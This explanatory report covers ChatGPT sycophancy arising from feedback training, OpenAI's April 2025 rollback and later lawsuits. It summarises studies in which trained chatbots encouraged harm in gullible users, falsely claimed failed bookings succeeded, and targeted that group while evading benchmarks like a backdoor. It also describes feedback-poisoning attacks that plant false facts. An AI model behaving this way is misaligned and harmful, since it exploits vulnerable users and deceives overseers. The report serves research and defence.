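In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". In its second, it said that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One of these changes was an additional reward built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", but it does not describe that reward. It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, as one would expect when people enjoy agreement and often cannot check what they read.

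OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately but "may have played a part", and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and that each of two changes cuts this lead by 0.3. Under the formula for the best new policy with $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of candor over flattery by $e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$:

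| Changes made | Lead of the candid answer | Odds of candor multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 148 |
| One | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| Both | −0.1 | 0.37 |

Training still favors candor after either change alone, but it favors flattery after both. A company that tests its changes one at a time would not see this until it tested them together.

No published experiment isolates the effect of the thumbs reward. To measure it, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that differed only in that reward, much as Meta did when it varied the weight on hearts. Testing every combination of the three named changes would take eight versions.

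Georgetown Law quotes two OpenAI staff members who later gave different explanations. Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior, said that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If McLaughlin is right, the system message caused some of the flattery and the training caused the rest. The rollback can't show how much each contributed, because OpenAI changed the system message on Sunday and the model on Monday.

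Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give the most definite account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This finding agrees with the company's statements but is worded much less cautiously, and they give no data for it that an outsider could check.

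Users' clicks cannot explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy at the time. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version among them. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. The April reward therefore probably made an existing fault worse.

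It is unclear whether clicks also contributed to the earlier fault. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that April seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used thumbs data in this way, after collecting it for a couple of years (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). That fits with OpenAI calling the reward "additional". But a few days earlier, OpenAI had written in a general description of its methods that it teaches its models with signals such as thumbs ratings, so earlier versions may have learned from clicks in another way.

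### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI reviewed new versions of ChatGPT in four main ways, and only one of them raised doubts about this update.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed questions | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
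| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests OpenAI required for a release measured sycophancy. The company had already published rules against sycophancy for its models, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

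OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because people in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both could be true if the team's concerns were never recorded as a formal test result. But if the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the specific fault before the release, and the company's summary makes their warning sound vaguer than it was.

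### Why an A/B test could not catch the error

An A/B test is a real safeguard against one kind of mistake. Suppose a company trains with a reward model that predicts clicks. Let $\Delta\hat c$ be the rise in the share of thumbs up that the reward model predicts for an update, $\Delta c$ the rise among real users, and $\Delta v$ the rise in the share of answers that are actually good. Then

$$\Delta\hat c-\Delta v=(\Delta\hat c-\Delta c)+(\Delta c-\Delta v)$$

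The left side is how much the reward overstates the improvement. The first term on the right is the reward model's error in predicting clicks, which an A/B test reveals by counting real clicks. The second term is the gap between what users click on and what is good for them. The test cannot reveal this gap because it never measures $v$.

Suppose the reward model predicts a rise of 10 percentage points, the A/B test finds a rise of 8, and careful reviewers would have found a fall of 8. The reward model overstates the improvement by 18 points, but the test reveals only 2 of them. Testing on more users would measure the 8-point rise more precisely without revealing the other 16 points of error. When training and approval both depend on how users react, any error in those reactions affects both.

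OpenAI seems to have used users' reactions at three stages. First, they supplied one of the rewards in training. Second, they helped to determine which version was chosen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how engineers built many versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful with tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. The version known internally as HH stood out. Since all the finalists had done well on the other tests, how much each one pleased users could easily have decided the result. Third, OpenAI gave HH's popularity more weight than the testers' doubts when deciding whether to launch.

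The A/B test also measured whether users came back. Four employees told the Times that users were more likely to return daily to HH, and by then the rate of return had become an important measure at the company. Return visits could correct for the bias in thumbs if people stopped using a chatbot that gave them bad advice, but a test lasting days or weeks may end before the advice has consequences. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic answers also made people more willing to use the AI again, so return visits can be biased toward sycophancy just as clicks can.

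A company also can't take a rise in daily use as proof that people are better off. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since people who are already lonely may turn to a chatbot more.

Users also helped to expose the fault. The most vocal users complained immediately, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched over the weekend after the release. These complaints need not contradict the A/B test, since people who post complaints are not a typical sample, and an average can rise while a minority strongly objects. The complaints were more informative than the test because users quoted the bad answers and explained what was wrong with them, while total thumbs show only which version got better ratings.

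Han and colleagues at Meta have proposed a narrower role for clicks in approving releases. After finding that predicted "Love" reactions closely tracked real ones across versions of Meta AI, they suggested blocking any release that lowers the predicted rate and requiring other checks before approving the rest.

That condition is essential, because the rule would have let the April update through if hearts had followed the same pattern as OpenAI's A/B results. The rule could also have blocked a less sycophantic replacement. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people were clearly less satisfied with a candid chatbot than with an ordinary one, so a company that corrects a sycophantic model should expect fewer positive clicks. The other checks would have to be able to stop a popular version and let a less popular one replace it.

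### What OpenAI promised

In its first statement, OpenAI said it would change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also said it would steer its models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of default personalities.

In the second statement, OpenAI said it would change how it approves models. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It would treat personality, reliability, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results looked good. It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers, and it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

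OpenAI's commitment to block a release despite good A/B results addresses the April failure most directly. Adding more test users would help much less if the company still recorded only whether they liked the answers. Volunteers who describe what they notice could help more, as the complaints in April did.

According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

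### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT's next default model, in August 2025. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), describes a more direct remedy than the system-prompt change. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

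This time the A/B test measured flattery directly, in a random sample of answers, whether or not users had clicked on them. The size of the improvement still depends on how the answers were scored. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scoring method for the reward and the test. If it did, the model could have learned forms of flattery that the method does not detect, and the test would not have shown them. A company that uses the same automatic grader to train and test a model can repeat the April mistake. Using separate graders reduces that risk.

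User reactions also remained part of the system through GPT-5's router, a program that selects which model answers each message. OpenAI says that it continuously trains the router on signals such as how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness. In the card's section on training, OpenAI does not say whether it still uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to reward the answers themselves.

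Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. But OpenAI had promised to favor long-term satisfaction, which is different from frequent use, and the memo shows how hard it is for a company to distinguish the two.

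GPT-4o itself stayed available to some users until February 13, 2026, when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it still scored higher for sycophancy than any other OpenAI model.

Published tests have since moved toward the related problems of emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI introduced tests for both in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for two new ChatGPT models, includes both kinds of test but lists none for sycophancy, though OpenAI may still run one internally. Tests of emotional reliance can't fully replace a sycophancy test, because a chatbot can praise a hopeless business plan without encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot.

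The GPT-5.6 card also records a case where offline and live results disagreed. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in live experiments, and said it would keep investigating. As in April, OpenAI gave live results more weight than a warning. But this time the live results were better suited to the question, because they measured what the model did rather than whether users liked it.

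OpenAI now also uses negative feedback as a source of test questions. It collects conversations in which users reported a factual error, and a grading model with web access checks the new model's answers. On these conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a check on whether the model repeats the error the user reported, and finds that Astra does so significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Users' reports only determine which conversations are tested, and the grader judges accuracy, so a mistaken report does not teach the model to avoid a correct answer. The method cannot find errors that users did not notice, and training on thumbs clicks rewards those errors most.

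### Investigations and lawsuits

American officials have since raised concerns about sycophancy in general, and some cite the April update as evidence. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena from New York's attorney general as part of an investigation by several states. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that the subpoena sought documents on sycophantic behavior, among many other subjects. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect its customers.

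Florida sued the company the same month. The Florida Attorney General alleges that sycophancy was a feature designed to draw users into deeper conversations, which would bring OpenAI more training data and subscriptions. PPC Land notes that the complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive". Eight more states sued on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that those suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement.

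OpenAI's statements establish that it added a thumbs-based reward, that it gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts, and that the model it released was sycophantic. The evidence that daily return rates played a role comes from what employees told the Times. The claim that OpenAI made its chatbot sycophantic on purpose is an allegation. The company says the April behavior was unintended, and its quick withdrawal of the update supports that. OpenAI may still have been careless, because a company can choose a version for its popularity without intending the flattery that made it popular.

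Several private lawsuits concern harm over longer periods. Alice Carrier's family argues that the dynamic OpenAI admitted in April was present, in a more acute form, throughout the months she used ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, died less than three weeks before the company explained the rollback, according to Lawdragon (2026), and so apparently before the update. The thumbs reward added in April cannot explain earlier harm. If sycophancy contributed to his death, it came from earlier versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not published a comparable account of how it trained them.

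## How a model can learn to target susceptible users

The April 2025 update flattered so many people that complaints appeared almost immediately. A chatbot that misled only a few susceptible users would draw fewer complaints, and its average ratings could still rise. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulations that training on users' feedback can produce such a chatbot. It calls a user "gameable" if a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means, such as deception or encouraging a dangerous habit. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were gameable, the model learned to recognize and target them while treating everyone else normally.

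### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected users' approval to conflict with users' interests.

| Setting | What the user wants | What earned high ratings from gameable users |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Help with a problem such as addiction, gambling or anger | Encouraging the harmful behavior |
| Booking | A flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket | Not admitting that the booking had failed |
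| Risky actions | Advice on whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication | Getting the user to go ahead, since the user then always enjoyed it |
| Politics | The chatbot's opinion on a political question | Strong agreement with the user's own view |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations. In the therapy-talk setting, each opening included a profile of the user's job, history and character traits, similar to one that a chatbot's memory feature might build up. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and only the chatbot could see the error message.

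Language models also simulated the users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. For risky actions, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead because Llama's reactions were not realistic enough. GPT-4o-mini also estimated how likely the user was to take the action, so the chatbot's advice affected what happened next.

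### Repeated training on the best and worst conversations

Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct served as the chatbot. In each round, it held a new batch of conversations. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO and used the updated version in the next round. They stopped when the ratings no longer rose and kept the version with the highest average rating, as a company probably would.

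The researchers used this indirect method because language models are bad at leaving feedback only occasionally, as people do. The method makes the simulated clicks cleaner and more plentiful than real ones. Only the most extreme conversations, one in eight, got a label.

The choice of KTO probably matters less. In early experiments, the researchers instead trained the chatbot to imitate its best-rated conversations, and it learned similar behavior, though more slowly and less reliably. They argue that flawed feedback is the root cause and that better training methods would make manipulation more effective.

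### What the chatbot learned when every user was gameable

Before training, Llama behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some about risky actions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The table shows the average rating from simulated users when all of them were gameable.

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.3 | 8.6 |
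| Booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Risky actions | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | 6.8 | 9.6 |

In therapy conversations, the chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medication from work to sell, it called the plan clever. In the booking setting, it falsely told users that it had made bookings, or carried on as if there had been no error. It learned to leave out the dangers of risky actions, and told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an essential drug would not make much difference. In politics, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

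Because these ratings measure what training rewarded rather than harm, the researchers measured harmful behavior separately, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They found that it rose in all four settings.

Some of the behavior spread to settings the chatbot had not been trained on. After training only on risky actions, it also lied about bookings, and its average rating for bookings rose from 2.9 to 7.7. But when it was trained on bookings, gameable users rated its therapy talk slightly lower.

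The researchers repeated the training with three sizes of Gemma-2, Google's family of open models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Harmful behavior increased substantially in these models too. The researchers put less effort into tuning the training for Gemma-2, so they expect these results to understate what the models could learn.

### How the chatbot singled out 2% of users

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to do harmful things, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others who preferred sound advice. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent.

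When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, the researchers gave it the same message from a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife, and changed only his character traits. When they described him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the chatbot offered to help him do so. When they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him to yell more often.

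| Chatbot | Average rating from gameable users | Average rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |

A company that released the chatbot in the last row would soon get complaints from its other users. Both groups rated the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users higher than the original, so the company would see no sign of a problem in its ratings. But ratings from gameable users rose only about half as much as when everyone was gameable, which suggests that the chatbot exploited them less consistently or less fully.

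A small calculation shows why targeting earns a model more reward. Suppose a share $g$ of users are gameable and reward only harmful answers, while everyone else rewards only honest ones. Each answer scores 1 if the user rewards it and 0 if not.

| Strategy | Average reward | With $g=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | $1-g$ | 0.98 |
| Harmful to everyone | $g$ | 0.02 |
| Harmful only to gameable users | $(1-g)+g$ | 1.00 |

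Targeting raises the average by only 0.02, which would be hard to notice in a company's statistics. Training can still produce it, because the formula for the best new policy applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes any information the chatbot has about the user. If that information reveals a gameable user, the formula multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 with $\beta=0.1$. This factor is the same whether gameable users make up 2% of the population or half of it. Their share mainly affects how many examples the chatbot can learn from, and 2% of a million rated conversations is 20,000. In an earlier version of the paper, Williams and colleagues (2024) reported little sign of the effect fading when the share was even smaller.

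### How much the chatbot needs to know about a user

The calculation assumes that the chatbot can always tell who is gameable. Suppose instead that it has only a cue, such as a phrase in the profile, that is $\ell$ times as common among gameable users as among others. A harmful answer then pays only if most users with the cue are gameable, which requires

$$\ell>\frac{1-g}{g}$$

If half of all users are gameable, any cue that is more common among them than among other users is enough. If only 2% are gameable, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common. The profiles in the 2% experiment easily met this condition because they described the relevant traits outright.

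Williams and colleagues also tried less revealing cues, in tests where half of the users were gameable. In one test, the only difference was that gameable users' profiles mentioned something red, such as a lucky armband, while other users' profiles mentioned something blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, so a cue doesn't have to describe a weakness. It learned to do this faster than when the profiles described gullibility. The researchers suggest that calling someone gullible may have made the chatbot more careful at first.

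In the hardest tests, the chatbot had no user profiles. The opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so it had to learn about users mainly from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

Under the simple scoring above, this imperfect targeting would score $0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.80=0.775$ if half of the users were gameable, while honesty with everyone would score 0.5. If only 2% were gameable and the chatbot made the same mistakes, targeting would score about 0.80 and honesty 0.98, so training would discourage the harmful answers. The danger to a small minority therefore depends heavily on how much information the chatbot has about its users.

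Whether a model learns to target susceptible users also depends on who clicks. If these users make up 2% of all users but click ten times as often as others, they supply about 17% of clicks. When a model is trained on clicked answers, a cue would then only have to be about five times as common among susceptible users as among others for harmful answers to be rewarded on balance.

The same reasoning explains why annotators are harder to target. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. If 2% of annotators were gameable, the model could not distinguish them from the rest, and being honest with everyone would get the most reward. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves and so reveal something about themselves.

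Some weaknesses are common to everyone, so a model can exploit them without identifying which users are susceptible. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) gives the example of people's limited view of what a chatbot does. None of the simulated users could see that a booking had failed, and an annotator who saw only the conversation could not have seen it either.

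### Why standard tests did not reveal the targeting

Williams and colleagues ran their chatbots through three public tests, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures how much a user's suggestion changes the accuracy of a model's answers to quiz questions. The second checks whether a model gives more favorable feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of math when the user claims to like it. The third measures how often a model produces toxic text when it completes sentences.

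| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The tests detected some of the change when every therapy user was gameable, but none when only 2% were. The test questions contained no user profiles, so they didn't trigger the harmful behavior. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but ordinary training on feedback created this one.

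The tests also covered different subjects from the training. None of them involved reporting a failed task, so the chatbot that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as the original.

The researchers recommend more specific tests and careful checks of conversations like those used in training. When given such conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected much of the harm in therapy talk and politics but often missed subtler harm in the other two settings. Usually only the developer can run this check, because outsiders do not have the training conversations.

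Tests of manipulation have since become more realistic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people change their beliefs or behavior. To detect the kind of targeting seen in the 2% experiment, such a test would also have to give the model information about each person and compare how it treats different people.

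Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal the targeting either. When Williams and colleagues asked a therapy chatbot to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In rare cases, it wrote openly about exploiting the user's weaknesses. They caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot arrived at its answer.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested this in a follow-up with a larger and newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. In one experiment, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, such as a suspicion that streetlights were watching them. Summaries of past conversations showed whether the user trusted AI or was skeptical of it. Training rewarded the model for agreeing with trusting users and for giving skeptical users sound answers. After reinforcement learning,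 the model agreed with many trusting users and corrected skeptical ones, but its reasoning rarely explained why it treated the two groups differently.

Biddulph and Carroll then left the model unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions to earn more reward. The resulting instructions described the targeting in plain language, and deleting those passages reduced the targeting. A developer could use this method to find out what behavior a set of clicks rewards before training a model on them.

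The follow-up supports the earlier result in a larger model, but the researchers again designed the reward to favor targeting, and half of the users were trusting. In most runs they asked the second model to look for ways to exploit the reward, so the method might not work as well when nobody suspects a problem.

### How far the remedies worked

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent harmful behavior by adding safety data, answers that annotators had already compared for helpfulness or safety. This helped little, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training examples. In therapy conversations, it also made the problem harder to detect. The chatbot's scores on the three public tests fell to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, all better than before any training, even though it still encouraged harmful behavior. A company relying on these tests would have concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

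The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a simple instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case, and substantial harm remained.

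In therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful ones, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained. This was probably because the more indulgent of these answers still got better ratings. Training then made the chatbot more indulgent in general, beyond any example it was trained on.

In the other two settings, the filter missed many harmful conversations. The researchers had given it the booking errors and told it that hiding them was deceptive. Filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned subtler ways to avoid negative feedback, which the filter often failed to recognize.

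Carroll compares removing one kind of manipulation to whack-a-mole, because the incentive for other kinds remains. At his talk, a listener asked whether a developer could identify susceptible users and exclude their feedback. Carroll thought a model's reasoning might help identify them but had no worked-out answer.

In the simple calculation, excluding gameable users' feedback would solve the problem, because honest answers would then earn the highest reward with everyone who remained. In practice, the developer would need a reliable way to find these users, and would lose their legitimate complaints unless it kept them for staff to review without using them as rewards.

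### Whether the results apply to real users

The main objection to the study is that its conclusion depends on feedback designed to produce it. The researchers instructed the simulated gameable users to reward validation of harmful plans, and a chatbot trained to please those users learned to validate harmful plans. The chatbot did not have to fool them, because they consistently rewarded encouragement and nothing else, even though their profiles described them as gullible. A real gullible person might also be persuaded by good advice.

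Williams and colleagues agree that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that always turn out well. They reply that they aimed to show that such behavior can emerge, not how common it would be. They also argue that the feedback has to be realistic for only a small minority of users, because the chatbot can learn to target only those users. This is a good answer to the claim that most people would never reward such advice. It is less convincing when the chatbot could not easily recognize the minority, because the profiles in the 2% experiment made recognition easy.

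The researchers did not test real users because repeatedly releasing and retraining a chatbot would be expensive, and doing so with people in crisis could be unethical. They point instead to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which training made a model better at convincing human evaluators without making it more accurate. They consider this a conservative estimate because users should be easier to exploit than evaluators the model knows nothing about. That experiment supports the claim that training can teach a model to mislead people, but it did not test whether a model would target particular people.

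Another limitation is that all of these models are much smaller than leading chatbots, although the Gemma-2 and Qwen results show that the behavior is not peculiar to one small model. A more capable model might be better at recognizing susceptible users from slight cues. But it might also start with stronger safety training, and so produce fewer harmful answers for a click-based reward to reinforce.

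Data from real conversations make the assumption about users more plausible. *Who's in Charge?* analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, in about 1 in 300. It also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Conversations where the answers posed a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs or values, or of leading them to act against their values, had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

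In about 50 cases, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs that Claude had validated and to have acted on those beliefs, for instance by ending relationships. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, so asking them for a second rating later might not have corrected the first.

This shows that some users approve of answers that may harm them, but not that Claude had learned to target anyone. Vulnerable users are not necessarily gameable, since many people in a crisis want honest advice.

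Williams and colleagues mention two widely reported cases in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to do serious harm, one on the companion app Replika and one on an app from Chai Research. Both companies were among the few publicly known to train on some form of user feedback. The cases are consistent with the simulations, but two are too few to show that the training was responsible.

### Memory and personalized models

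Chatbots with a memory feature keep information about a user between conversations, which gives them more cues. Carroll concludes that any information a model has about a user can help it exploit that user's weaknesses.

Memory can also increase sycophancy without any training on clicks, as the earlier experiment with user profiles showed. In that study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement also rose when the model was given a past conversation with a different person, while long neutral text slightly reduced it. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from personal conversation in general rather than from adapting to the individual.

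The way a chatbot stores memories also affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with simply giving the model the earlier conversation, using five models. The memory systems made the models more sycophantic, and much of the increase came from the step that selects what to remember. But *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 4 Scout did not become more sycophantic when given user profiles, nor did GPT 5.1 when given earlier conversations with the user.

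These memory experiments show that some models already agree more with users they know something about. None of the experiments trained a model on clicks, so they do not show a model learning to target susceptible users. But training on clicks can only reinforce answers that a model sometimes gives, and memory may lead a model to give more of the agreeable answers that susceptible users would reward.

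A company could go further and train a separate version of the model for each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each person wants, but acknowledges that such a system could tailor manipulation to someone's emotional vulnerabilities. It could also gradually change the person's preferences to suit the company.

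Williams and colleagues (2024) expect user-specific models to make targeting worse. A shared model has to learn which users are gameable, and feedback from the other 98% makes it less likely to give harmful answers to anyone it can't identify as gameable. A model trained only on one gameable user's clicks doesn't have to tell users apart, and it gets no feedback from other users that would make it more honest. But separate models would keep that user's clicks from changing the answers other people get.

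A developer who trains one model for all users could remove profiles and stored memories from rated conversations before training. The chatbot would then be less able to learn that a particular trait predicts a thumbs up for harmful answers, but it would also learn less about legitimate differences between users, such as who wants vegan recipes. The conversations themselves would still contain some cues, and in the hardest simulations these were enough for the chatbot to treat gameable users differently.

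## Malicious, strategic and coordinated clicking

Gameable users reward harmful answers because they like those answers. Other people click to change what a chatbot tells everyone else, which is called feedback poisoning. A scammer might want the chatbot to describe a fake investment site as reputable. A user who finds the chatbot slightly too cautious might press thumbs down on every warning so that their opinion counts for more than those of people who click occasionally. A politician's supporters might agree to press thumbs up on every flattering answer about their candidate.

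Malicious, strategic and coordinated clicking require different defenses. A developer can check whether an investment site is genuine, but not whether a user is exaggerating an opinion. A politician's supporters who coordinate their clicks may all be real people who click only once or twice each, so none of them looks suspicious individually.

### How rare clicks help a small group

Suppose users give 1,000 sincere thumbs up across a million answers, about the rate at which Meta's users left hearts. A group that adds 200 more would then supply a sixth of all positive labels. If 800,000 satisfied users had all clicked, the same 200 would be about one positive label in 4,000.

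The group has more influence on subjects that few people ask about. Let $u$ and $d$ be the numbers of sincere thumbs up and thumbs down on one kind of answer. The logistic reward model scores that kind of answer at about $\log(u/d)$. If the group adds $m$ thumbs up, the score becomes $\log((u+m)/d)$, a rise of

$$\log\left(1+\frac{m}{u}\right)$$

Under the formula for the best new policy, this multiplies the odds of such an answer by $(1+m/u)^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the effect of 200 coordinated thumbs up.

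| Sincere thumbs up on the subject | Group's share of thumbs up | Odds multiplied by, with $\beta=1$ | With $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 67% | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 91% | 11 | 121 |

The formula does not include clicks on other subjects, so only sincere thumbs-up clicks on the same kind of answer dilute the group's effect. This assumes that the reward model can distinguish between subjects. A cruder model would spread the group's influence thinly over many similar answers.

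Correcting for selection bias can increase the group's influence. If each thumbs up has a weight of 500, as in the earlier example, its 200 clicks would count as feedback from 100,000 people who do not exist.

### Planting a false statement

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) showed that users' clicks can teach a model false facts. Companies had some reason to think this could not happen, because users can rate only what the model writes, and researchers had often described preference training as changing a model's tone and style but not its knowledge.

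The attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but cannot access the training data or edit the model's answers. The attacker words a prompt so that the model produces a chosen falsehood on some tries and an ordinary answer on others, and then gives the falsehood a thumbs-up. Training on these clicks makes the model more likely to repeat the falsehood in reply to the attacker's prompts. Because the model uses the same parameters to answer everyone, some of the increase carries over to other people's ordinary questions.

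The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, which they trained with KTO. In one experiment, they tried to train the model to treat an imaginary jungle animal called a "wag" as real. They used 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset that Zephyr had already been trained on, so these should have had little effect. Afterwards, they gave the model pairs of statements, one false and one ordinary, and recorded which one it assigned a higher probability.

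| Source of the false examples | Questions on which the model favored the falsehood |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% |
| Ordinary user, simpler prompts | 51% |
| Ordinary user, prompts that also contained the question | 65% |
| Attacker who writes training examples directly | 97% |

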